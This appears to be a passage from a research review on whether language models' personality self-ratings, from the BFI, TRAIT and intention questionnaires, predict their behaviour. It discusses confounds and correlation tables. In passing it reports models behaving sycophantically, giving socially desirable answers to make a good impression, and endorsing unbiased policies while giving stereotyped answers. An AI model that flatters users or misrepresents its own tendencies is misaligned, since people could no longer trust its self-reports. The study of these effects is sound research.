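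Chance differences in which situations were included are a much weaker explanation for the gaps between TRAIT and its source questionnaires. With about 1,000 scenarios per trait, they should change a score by only a point or two. But writing more scenarios of the same kind doesn't remove a consistent slant. If GPT-4 tended to set sociable options against urgent deadlines, a thousand such scenarios would still give low extraversion scores.

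### Describing oneself and advising someone else

Some of the difference between TRAIT and BFI scores may arise because TRAIT asks mostly for advice, while the BFI asks for self-description. The two can differ without either being false. For example, a shy careers adviser who never attends networking events might still recommend them to clients. Lee and colleagues illustrate the supposed discrepancy by contrasting a question about whether a model is outgoing with a request to recommend a hobby, but a sensible hobby recommendation depends on the user.

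The scores may also differ when a model is playing a character. In Song and colleagues' persona test, the models could report the values of an 80-year-old without giving higher probabilities to the replies an 80-year-old would be more likely to endorse.

Even on a questionnaire, it may be unclear whom the model should describe. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and other topics. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores. Models at one end of this dimension agreed more with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with socially desirable statements.

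To test whether claims about experience were involved, the researchers also told the models to answer as a typical human. For each statement, they divided the variance between models under the neutral prompt, which didn't specify who was answering, by the variance under the human prompt. The statements with the highest ratios included ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The models seem to agree more about what people are like than about whether a chatbot should claim to be like them. A score based on the high-ratio statements correlated at .86 with the main dimension.

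This could explain poor rank agreement on a trait like neuroticism. One model may say that it worries a lot and another may deny having feelings, even though both would give the same advice to a nervous user. However, six properties of the statements that people rated, including inner experience and desirability, explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly each statement was related to the dimension.

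Two earlier results suggest that different questions are not the only reason the scores differ. Taubenfeld and colleagues used advice in both formats, and the gap on impulsiveness remained. Contreras asked the models about their own responses in both formats and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores. To measure the effect of the question, a researcher could give models the same TRAIT scenarios twice, once as a user's request for advice and once as a situation the model is in. If the scores barely changed, we could set aside the difference in questions as an explanation for TRAIT.

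### When self-ratings do predict behaviour

A broad trait may be the wrong thing to ask about. According to research that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, the correlation between a personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds .20 in people, whereas the correlation between intention and behaviour is about .47. Kocielnik's team therefore based their specific ratings on the theory of planned behaviour, which says that people's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have.

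When the ratings and tasks were in the same conversation, these specific ratings correlated with behaviour on the honesty, sycophancy and card-game tasks at .40 on average, which is within the human range. This is the best available evidence against the view that models' self-ratings contain no information about their behaviour. Of the 88 Big Five correlations across the 11 models, only three were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Some of the earlier failures may have come from asking about traits too broad to predict behaviour on a single task, even in people.

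However, the shared conversation may have produced some of this agreement. Kocielnik and colleagues never told the models to act consistently, but a question about whether a model intends to defer to others could work as a mild instruction. The table adds the results from separate conversations, and its last two columns show how well the ratings and the behaviour each matched between the two setups:

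| Task | Ratings and behaviour, shared | Ratings and behaviour, separate | Ratings across setups | Behaviour across setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

On sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar ratings whether the questions and the task were in the same conversation or separate ones, but their behaviour changed completely. Having the questions in the conversation therefore seems to have influenced the behaviour itself. The ratings were not measuring a stable tendency that the separate task missed. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations (.65 and .66). The correlation for Qwen3-235B fell from .72 in the same conversation to −.14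 in separate ones.

The results for honesty and implicit bias look more durable, but the scoring method can produce a strong correlation even when a model's behaviour never changes. For each task, the models rated two opposed policies, such as sorting words without bias and sorting them by fast intuition. The researchers then scored the behaviour by how well it fitted each policy. Suppose a model rates the unbiased policy 6 and the intuitive policy 3, and shows the same amount of stereotyping every time. Its behaviour fits the intuitive policy, so the higher rating always goes with the poorer fit and the correlation is −1.

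Much of the −.66 could come from a constant mismatch of this sort. That mismatch would still be a useful warning that models approve of being unbiased and then give stereotyped answers, but it wouldn't mean that a stronger intention leads to more bias. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty result provisional because the two honesty policies use different measures of behaviour, which prevents a clean comparison.

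Giving the models characters to play made their self-ratings steadier across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't restore the overall correlation in any model that had lost it. The correlation rose only from −.07 to .09 for sycophancy, and it fell from .53 to .38 for honesty.

These four tasks are not scenario tests, so the results don't directly explain why the BFI and TRAIT disagree. They do suggest that asking a model how it would advise someone who has a deadline and a party invitation should predict its TRAIT answers better than asking whether it is outgoing. If such narrow questions also failed to predict those answers, even when asked just before the scenario, the breadth of the Big Five would no longer be a good explanation for the disagreement. The evidence from Ai and colleagues' matched pairs is mixed, since GPT-4's ratings and choices correlated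 at .56 but the average for their five models was .22.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The tendency to agree with statements and the dependence of answers on the situation are the easiest causes to isolate. Balancing a questionnaire with reverse-keyed statements largely cancels the effect of agreement, and using many varied scenarios averages out the effect of the situation. Neither cause seems to explain the whole difference in scores alone, but existing studies don't rule out that both together do. Contreras used balanced questionnaires but only five scenarios per trait, while Lee and colleagues used about 1,000 scenarios per trait but unbalanced questionnaires.

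Recognising the trait and favouring flattering answers are much harder to tell apart, because a model has to identify roughly what a statement measures before it can choose the flattering answer. Salecha and colleagues' extra questions probably made both easier. Song and colleagues' rewriting made the traits less obvious, but it may also have changed how desirable the statements sounded. Okada and colleagues came closest to separating the two by pairing statements that still described the traits openly but were equally flattering, which removed most of the distortion. This suggests that recognising a trait distorts scores less when no answer is obviously more flattering, at least for models instructed to make a good impression.

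Kocielnik and colleagues' design separates the effect of question type from the effect of the shared conversation, and both matter. But their specific questions are narrower than the Big Five's and are also about what the model is about to do. Either difference could explain the improvement, so it remains unclear whether a narrower questionnaire would agree better with scenarios in which the model advises someone else.
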